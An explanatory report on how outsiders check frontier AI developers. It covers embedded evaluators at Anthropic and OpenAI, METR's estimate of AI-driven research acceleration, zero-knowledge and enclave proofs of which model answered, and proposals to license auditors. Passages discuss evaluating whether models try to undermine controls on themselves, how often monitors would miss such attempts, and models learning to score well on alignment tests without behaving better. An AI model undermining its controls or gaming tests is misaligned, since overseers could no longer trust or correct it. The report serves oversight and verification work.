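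On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that the company would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could keep it by partnering with an evaluator who visits for a week and sees only one model.

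### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

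If METR found that a safety monitor had failed for a month, and one redaction category covered "details of security systems", Anthropic could reasonably remove the description of how the monitor works. It could also try to interpret the category broadly enough to include the failure itself. The ban on vetoes should protect METR's main conclusion, but how much detail readers get depends on how Anthropic interprets its own categories.

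Anthropic has other evaluators with less access and more limited rights to publish. One is SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

The largest of these evaluators is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead its work. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture will try to provoke failures in models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

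Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and Accenture does not seem to fully meet that standard.

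The money is small relative to Accenture's revenue. Even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's fees, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But losing the contract could matter a great deal to Faculty, whose staff will lead the evaluations. Accenture's own use of Claude could also influence it in either direction. It has a reason to want faults found, because they could affect its own work, but also a reason not to publicise faults in a product it has adopted so widely.

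### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Each has its own task and gets access to what OpenAI thinks the task requires. This can include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

Apollo has the widest scope. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

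1. Training did not reward models for undermining controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about it, someone could detect that reasoning.

The strength of the evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a model made three attempts during the four months. If OpenAI's monitors catch 60% of attempts, the chance that they missed all three is 0.4³, or about 6%, so clean records would be fairly reassuring. If they catch only 10%, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%, and clean records would provide little reassurance.

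METR has a narrower task. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample saved versions of the model, read records of its attempts at tasks, and choose what to investigate within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

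Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests and how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, a selection of the alignment tests and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publish what they asked for and what they got.

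Goodfire's researchers will study the internal activity of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is a fitting description. If outsiders mainly help a company's engineers find faults, the models may become safer, but the public does not get an independent judgement.

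OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for a secure site, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The rules on conflicts include disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Conflicts can also arise between organisations. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire evidently valued its independence, but an evaluator that might get another such offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

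OpenAI's rule on staff interviews could be the most restrictive for Apollo. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the monitor's logs for the gap and publish if it found one. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish what the employee had said.

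This rule is reasonable in part, because employees can be wrong and a formal statement, unlike an anonymous remark, makes OpenAI accountable for the facts. But an employee's account is most valuable when the company has kept no record of what happened, because Apollo may then have no other way to find out.

The two companies' terms compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR's is close to that of the company's own risk assessors; others get less | The company approves access for each task |
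| Duration | Amodei pledged ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Payment | Pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact within set categories but has no veto | Evaluators publish; OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Remedy | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they mattered | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee; Apollo and Transluce can disclose how limits affected their conclusions |

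Under Transluce's terms, its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This protection is useful because the executives who request redactions cannot keep the full report from the people who oversee them.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models are one of Apollo's main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users while the released ones did not, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. The Transluce employees who take part also need OpenAI's approval, though OpenAI says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

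### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The first major result came from METR's work at Anthropic. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speedup comes from AI.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, compared with one for the review of the pilot risk report. They also studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they had employee surveys and results for unreleased models.

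To measure the pace of improvement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
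| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis. With some other methods, the acceleration almost disappears. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, making Anthropic's progress look slower by comparison, in which case 1.9 could still be about right.

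METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and answers). It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa notes that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

METR also judged that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, and guessed its share at about 80%. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes an extra year of progress each year, and AI would account for roughly 0.8 of that extra year. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

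METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. This claim goes well beyond METR's findings. The tests used in the index have clear answers, and how well they predict performance on the open-ended parts of research is uncertain.

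### Most of the best evidence is missing

METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

That reason is plausible. Competitors would want details of why Anthropic is progressing faster, and helping them catch up could increase the risk. An assessment of how often models misbehave would probably reveal fewer trade secrets, so embedded evaluators may be able to publish more evidence on that subject.

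For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while the rules it announced in October limit redactions to set categories. METR started work in August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Readers will need later assessments to judge how well the October terms work.

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

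This right prevents the most misleading outcome, in which readers mistake a selection of the evidence for all of it. METR's readers know that the published charts do not support the conclusion on their own. If the report didn't mention the missing material, they might assume that the charts did. Disclosure also gives Anthropic a reason to redact less, because each significant redaction attracts attention and makes the assessment less convincing.

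However, readers still can't check the reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another statistician might have concluded from the same figures that AI caused 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, but outsiders can't find out without the redacted evidence. Anyone can test the models that Anthropic has released, so outsiders can partly check how fast the scores have risen. They have much less evidence about the cause, because assessing it requires internal records of how Anthropic's staff use AI.

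Readers would have more reason to trust the conclusion if a second evaluator, working from different assumptions, reached a similar one from the same redacted evidence.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not really independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also thinks the proposal looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. The essay came out a month before Anthropic published its terms.

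The argument about independence is more about personal ties than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

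METR works unpaid and is funded mainly by donations, which it cannot accept from employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses the conflicts it cannot remove. These safeguards give good reason to doubt that Anthropic could buy a favourable report, but they do not show that METR's staff would be as critical of friends as they would be of strangers.

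It would be hard to find evaluators who understand how companies train these models but know nobody who works there. Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends at Anthropic, but the firm has a commercial relationship with it. The two evaluators might therefore make different mistakes, which would make a second opinion more valuable. But Anthropic gives them different access and publication rights, so the public may not be able to compare their conclusions.

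METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership. Six people at Anthropic would be more than a fifth of them, and METR has also agreed to work inside OpenAI. In August, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over the previous six months. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for about 140 years of one evaluator's work. METR can afford to grow, but it has to compete with the AI companies for people with the right skills.

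The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. METR also could not order Anthropic to delay a model or fix a fault. It could embarrass Anthropic by saying publicly that it had lost access, but Anthropic might accept the embarrassment rather than stop a valuable training run.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would protect evaluators against a company revoking their access better than any company policy could.

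In November, METR used its access to report that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, while the company's public position was that they had not. This makes the suggestion that Anthropic wanted to evade oversight look weaker, because a company looking for a compliant evaluator would not have wanted that result. METR might still soften a finding that threatened its access, and one unwelcome report cannot rule this out.

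### OpenAI's pilot and Altman's pledge

OpenAI has faced a different complaint, that it promised more than it delivered. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

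The best evidence for the complaint comes from Transluce, which agreed to the terms but says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An employee working on alignment would not normally have to leave after six weeks.

OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which he sees as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. OpenAI could be fulfilling the accord while retreating from the pledge, because the accord commits it to less than Altman promised.

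Even so, Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, the evaluators are credible and the questions are important. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details.

Starting small is a reasonable way to test security and working methods. An evaluator with a narrow task can also produce a clear answer to one question, whereas six people free to look anywhere might take months to decide where to begin. But Amodei and Altman proposed embedding evaluators partly so that outsiders could verify whether companies keep their promises, so a company should not be able to choose which promises the evaluators check.

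Apollo Research considers the right to explain its working conditions an essential part of its agreement, and calls this "meta-transparency". It will list both the questions it could assess and those it could not. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator used the same format, readers could easily see that one had six weeks and another had four months.

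Their findings will still be hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights. She also said that testing only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, since a weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one. Embedded evaluators could test the whole system that employees use, if their agreements allow it.

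### Evidence before audits

Cotra worries that people are discussing "verifying" and "auditing" too early. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models better behaved or just taught them to do well on the tests.

An accountant can audit a company's profits because accountants largely agree on how to calculate them. But if two embedded evaluators each found 20 cases in which a model ignored an instruction, one might consider this a minor fault and the other a warning of something worse, and no accepted rule would settle who was right. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can debate it and gradually work out standards.

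METR's November assessment illustrates the problem. Its evidence was open to several interpretations, its staff did not all agree, and the public could not see most of the material that the staff had found most important. Readers could learn METR's judgement, but outside researchers could do little to improve on its methods.

Anthropic answers that it cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This works better for questions that have an agreed method of answering them, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day. Cotra's argument is stronger for questions without one, because an expert's private judgement is a poor substitute for public debate.

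Delaying disclosure could sometimes satisfy both sides. Details of a training method may be very useful to competitors today but much less so in two years. If companies agreed to release the evidence they had redacted after a fixed period, researchers could check old assessments and learn which evaluators had judged well. Information that would help someone build a weapon would have to stay secret for longer.

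### Evaluators as targets for hackers

Evaluators who learn a company's secrets become attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. It considered both near misses and increased its spending on security.

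Each additional evaluator gives attackers another way in. If four outside organisations each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. METR could be an especially attractive target because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The companies can reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own premises and machines. Anthropic gave METR's staff company equipment, and OpenAI provides Transluce with devices and a workspace. This may be safer than sending confidential files to an outside office, because an attacker who broke into the evaluator's own network would find less to steal, though evaluators would still remember some of what they saw. But a dishonest company could watch what evaluators look for, since they work on computers it controls.

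## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about models that stay secret

Once an embedded evaluator leaves a company, they cannot tell whether it still serves the model they tested. An outsider who tests through the public interface sees only the answers, so they cannot be sure which model is producing them even during the test. Cryptography and special hardware can partly solve this problem while the developer keeps its weights secret.

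A dispute over the public leaderboard LMArena made the gap widely known in April 2025. LMArena shows people two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and ranks models by which answers people prefer. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted in Willison (2025), credited "an experimental chat version" with an LMArena score of 1417, but the version people could download was a different model.

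LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

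Meta had disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, but LMArena complained, in a statement that Willison also quotes, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Because Maverick's weights were public, LMArena could test the released model within days. Nobody outside a company can do that if the company keeps its weights secret.

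### Detecting a switch from the answers alone

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether customers could catch a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. The substitute might be a smaller model, or a quantised copy of the advertised one, with weights stored less precisely to reduce running costs.

| Method | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
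| Ask the model what it is | Often the model's family and maker | A hidden instruction can make it give another name, and it rarely knows its own size |
| Train a classifier on writing style | Different models, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, on quantised copies |
| Compare many answers statistically | Some switches in larger models | No better than chance when 20% of answers come from the substitute |
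| Run a standard benchmark | A much weaker model | Quantised copies score almost the same, and a provider can recognise benchmark questions |
| Compare the probabilities behind each word | Even small changes to the weights | Needs a genuine copy of the model, and the provider can withhold the probabilities |

The benchmark results illustrate how small the differences can be. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.17% and its quantised copy 77.84%. Suppose an auditor knows the genuine score and wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.33 points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of questions needed is about:

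n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.78 × 0.22 / 0.0033² ≈ 97,000

MMLU has about 14,000. An auditor could manage with fewer by comparing the two models question by question, but that requires a genuine copy.

Researchers keep improving these tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a statistical profile of each of 16 models and uses it to estimate what share of a reseller's answers came from a different model. This approach suits checks on resellers because the auditor can get genuine answers from the developer for comparison, but it is much less useful when the developer is under suspicion. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method was reliable against a determined provider.

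### A fingerprint, a proof and a sealed computer

A commitment is a published fingerprint of a file. To make one, the developer runs the model's weights through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string or to work backwards from the string to the weights. If Meta had published a fingerprint of the Maverick version on the leaderboard, anyone who downloaded the public version could have computed its fingerprint and seen that the two did not match.

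A zero-knowledge proof can establish which model produced a particular answer, which a commitment cannot do because it only fixes the weights. The developer proves that it has weights matching the published fingerprint and that running them on a given prompt produces a given answer. The person who checks the proof learns nothing else about the weights.

The checker verifies the calculation without repeating all of it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, in which the developer writes out the calculation as a grid of numbers, with fixed rules linking the cells. For example, to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 in whole numbers, the developer also enters the remainder, 2, in the grid. The rules then require that 17 equal 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder be less than 5.

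The proof system turns the grid into polynomials, and a false entry breaks an equation that the polynomials should satisfy. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the checker compares them at a point picked at random from q possibilities, then:

P(missing the error) ≤ d / q

If the polynomials have a degree of one billion and the checker picks at random from 10³⁰ possible points, the chance that two different polynomials agree at the chosen point is at most 1 in 10²¹. The developer has to commit to the polynomials before it learns which point the checker will use. It also mixes in random numbers so that the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

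A trusted execution environment, or enclave, achieves something similar. It is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When software starts in the enclave, the chip computes the software's fingerprint and signs it with that key. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, using the manufacturer's public key. An enclave needs far less arithmetic than a zero-knowledge proof, so it is much faster, but the checker has to trust the manufacturer.

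### One audit from start to finish

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines commitments and enclaves into a full procedure. Suppose a vendor wants to keep its loan model secret, an auditor wants to keep its test secret, and a bank wants to know that it is using the model the auditor tested.

1. The vendor publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The auditor prepares 1,000 pairs of invented applicants who differ only in postcode. A regulator approves the test, and the vendor never sees it.
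3. An enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect, and it generates a new encryption key. The chip attests to both, so the vendor and the auditor know that only this enclave can read what they send.
4. The vendor sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall result, for example that 4% of the pairs got clearly different scores.
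6. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.
7. When the bank scores a real applicant, the model runs in another enclave, which refuses to load weights that do not match the log. The bank gets the score along with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

For the last step, the vendor could instead run the model on ordinary computers and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each score. The first enclave would then have to record the kind of fingerprint the proof system uses.

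The vendor can't tune its model to a test it has never seen, and it can't update the model without the bank noticing, because any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. But every update needs a new audit before the bank can rely on the result, which could burden a vendor that updates its model monthly.

The log also has to include every run, or a vendor could submit many versions and publicise the best. For example, it could submit ten versions that would each get 80% right on average on a 1,000-question test, then publicise only the highest score.

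standard deviation = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If chance affects the ten scores independently, the best of them will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A reader who can see all ten runs in the log can allow for this.

### What the working systems cost

Researchers have used these methods to build at least three systems. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to audit a model and its training. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of their enclave audit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which generates a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

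| | ZkAudit | Attestable Audits | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Small image classifiers and a small recommender | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, quantised | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights |
| Cost of running it | 48 to 328 seconds to prove one training step on one image | About 48 times the price of using a GPU | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use |
| Time to check | 10 milliseconds per proof | Time to verify a signature | 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens |
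| What the checker trusts | Cryptography | Amazon's hardware | Cryptography and the checking software |

ZkAudit is the oldest of the three and the only one that covers training. The developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An outsider can then ask about either, such as whether the data include a copyrighted image or whether a recommender suppresses certain posts, and the developer answers with a proof. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a recommender and $108 for an image classifier.

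Those costs would rise steeply for larger models. At 48 seconds per image, a single pass through a million training images would take one machine about a year and a half. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs about a finished model's answers. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture. It proves which data the developer used, but doesn't protect against earlier tampering with that data.

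The enclave prototype was slow mainly because it ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. A test that generated 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with about 8 minutes and $0.12 on a GPU. The same test on an ordinary processor without an enclave would cost $2.61, so the enclave only about doubled the price. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU cost matches the $2.61 price, which excludes the enclave.

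Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on Nvidia's H100 and found that the enclave reduced throughput by 15% for one request at a time and by less than 3% for 64 at once. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong objection for a model of that size. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues found that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which was a problem for larger models.

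Their prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so they tested a quantised version. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the full model, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. The enclave can attest that the quantised model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a bank using the full model would have a certified result for a slightly different model.

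FlashProve works on a far larger model, Maverick, which was at the centre of the leaderboard dispute. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The developer first takes 39 minutes to create a commitment to the weights, which covers about 16 million requests. A customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment, and then a proof of about 19 MB for each 1,024-token request.

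Proving is this fast partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. A model that used all of them would probably be much slower to prove.

Even at 72 times the normal computing cost, hardly any company would prove every answer, but it may not have to. Suppose the bank asks for proofs of a random one in 1,000 answers, which would add about 7% to the vendor's computing. If the vendor secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of answers, it can't produce valid proofs for those. After 300 requests for proof, the chance that none of them has hit a substituted answer is:

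0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

By comparison, the statistical test that Cai and colleagues tried could not detect the substitution when 20% of the answers came from a substitute model. With proofs, though, the vendor must not know which answers the bank will check until it has sent them. The contract must also treat a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the vendor could blame a technical fault.

Methods that need less computation give less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the provider commit to the intermediate results of a calculation and then reveal a small random sample of them. This cut the time needed from minutes to milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights. *TOPLOC* summarises a model's internal activity in a compact code, and in its own tests it detected every change of model, prompt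 or precision. But the checker needs the model's weights to recompute the code, so outsiders cannot use TOPLOC to check a secret model.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where nobody wants to rely on trust, sampling for large volumes of live answers, and enclaves where everyone trusts the hardware. This division seems sensible, and a single audit could combine these methods.

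FlashProve's software is not fully verified either. Its developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts true statements, rejects false ones and keeps the weights secret. But Pogorelec notes that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. No one has formally verified the program that generates FlashProve's proofs. A bug in that program could not make a sound checker accept a false answer, but it might leak information about the weights. A leak would not have mattered in the experiment because Maverick's weights are public, but a developer with secret weights would have reason to wait before using FlashProve.

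Developers may want this technology for their own protection. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on AI verification, noted that it could help them detect insiders or attackers who tamper with a model in use. The workshop also considered it technically feasible and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running. Developers are therefore more likely to adopt the technology than if only auditors benefited, although Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes the release of FlashProve as "intermediate progress".

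### What a valid proof leaves open

If every signature in the loan audit is valid, the bank knows that its model got a certain result on a certain test, but not whether the test was a good one. Secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to notice anything the test leaves out. To remedy this, the auditor could publish the test once it is no longer in use. Anyone could then use the fingerprint in the log to confirm that it was the real test, and judge whether it was adequate. An enclave could also run white-box tests without exposing the weights, but someone would still have to choose the right ones.

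An answer also depends on more than the weights. A vendor could leave them unchanged but add a hidden instruction to every prompt or remove a filter. To detect this, the bank needs an attestation that covers the instructions and surrounding software as well as the weights.

A proof about one model also cannot reveal that another exists. A company could commit to a well-behaved model and use it for every customer while its own staff used a more dangerous one that nobody would request a proof for. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But to rule out a secret training run, an inspector would need to account for all of a company's chips, including those the company offered no proofs for.

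Enclaves also rely on hardware that may not be secure. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known kinds of attack, some of which extract secrets by observing a chip from outside the enclave. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection Nvidia claims for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks are a greater concern when a developer owns its data centre than when it rents computers from Amazon, because an owner can open the machines.

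Running the audit on two manufacturers' hardware would make a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each manufacturer's enclave has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the other. If the bank requires matching results from both, a forger has to break both:

P(forged result possible) = 0.05² = 0.25%

P(weights or test can leak) = 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

With one enclave, both figures would be 5%, so the bank would probably prefer two. The vendor would prefer one because it has more to lose from a leak.

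### The proposals of 2020

Much of this work follows a programme that Brundage, Avin and colleagues set out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020). They argued that principles were not enough because outsiders could not tell whether companies followed them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could be false and that people could test against evidence. This standard is looser than mathematical proof, and most of their ten recommendations were about institutions or ordinary software.

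The security features they proposed for AI chips are now sold commercially as GPU enclaves. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, has become routine at the largest developers, and several companies have paid outsiders for finding flaws. Interpretability research has grown. The EU has written record-keeping and incident reporting into law, though most of those duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In 2024 the US government began a pilot programme to give academics more computing power, another of the recommendations.

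Progress on measuring computing power has been slower. Brundage and colleagues wanted at least one developer to account in great detail for the computing power used in one project, so that others could adopt the method. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations now gives developers a legal reason to keep count, but outsiders still have no established way to check the figures. A way to check them would help with undeclared models, which proofs about individual answers cannot address.

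The first recommendation from Brundage and colleagues was a task force to work out how to conduct and fund outside audits. Outside audits now exist, but nobody has settled how to fund them, so Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Brundage and colleagues also warned that some important claims cannot be verified, and that public agencies and standards bodies would still be needed to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

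## Proposals to license private auditors and to oversee them

The developers of the most capable AI models choose their own outside evaluators and can withdraw the evaluators' access. If a developer also pays its evaluator, as Anthropic will pay Accenture, the evaluator has a financial reason to please the developer. Researchers, companies and legislators have therefore proposed that a public body license private auditors of AI companies and check their work. The main precedent is the reform of financial auditing after the collapse of Enron, an American energy company.

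### Financial auditing before and after Enron

Enron hid debts and inflated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work such as consulting, so Andersen could lose much more than the audit fee if it upset Enron. Accounting firms mostly policed one another through peer review. A few weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte finished a review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

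In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit overseen by the US securities regulator. The PCAOB registers the auditors of listed companies, writes standards, inspects samples of their audits, and can fine firms or bar them. Most of its money comes from fees on listed companies. The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company being audited still pays for the audit.

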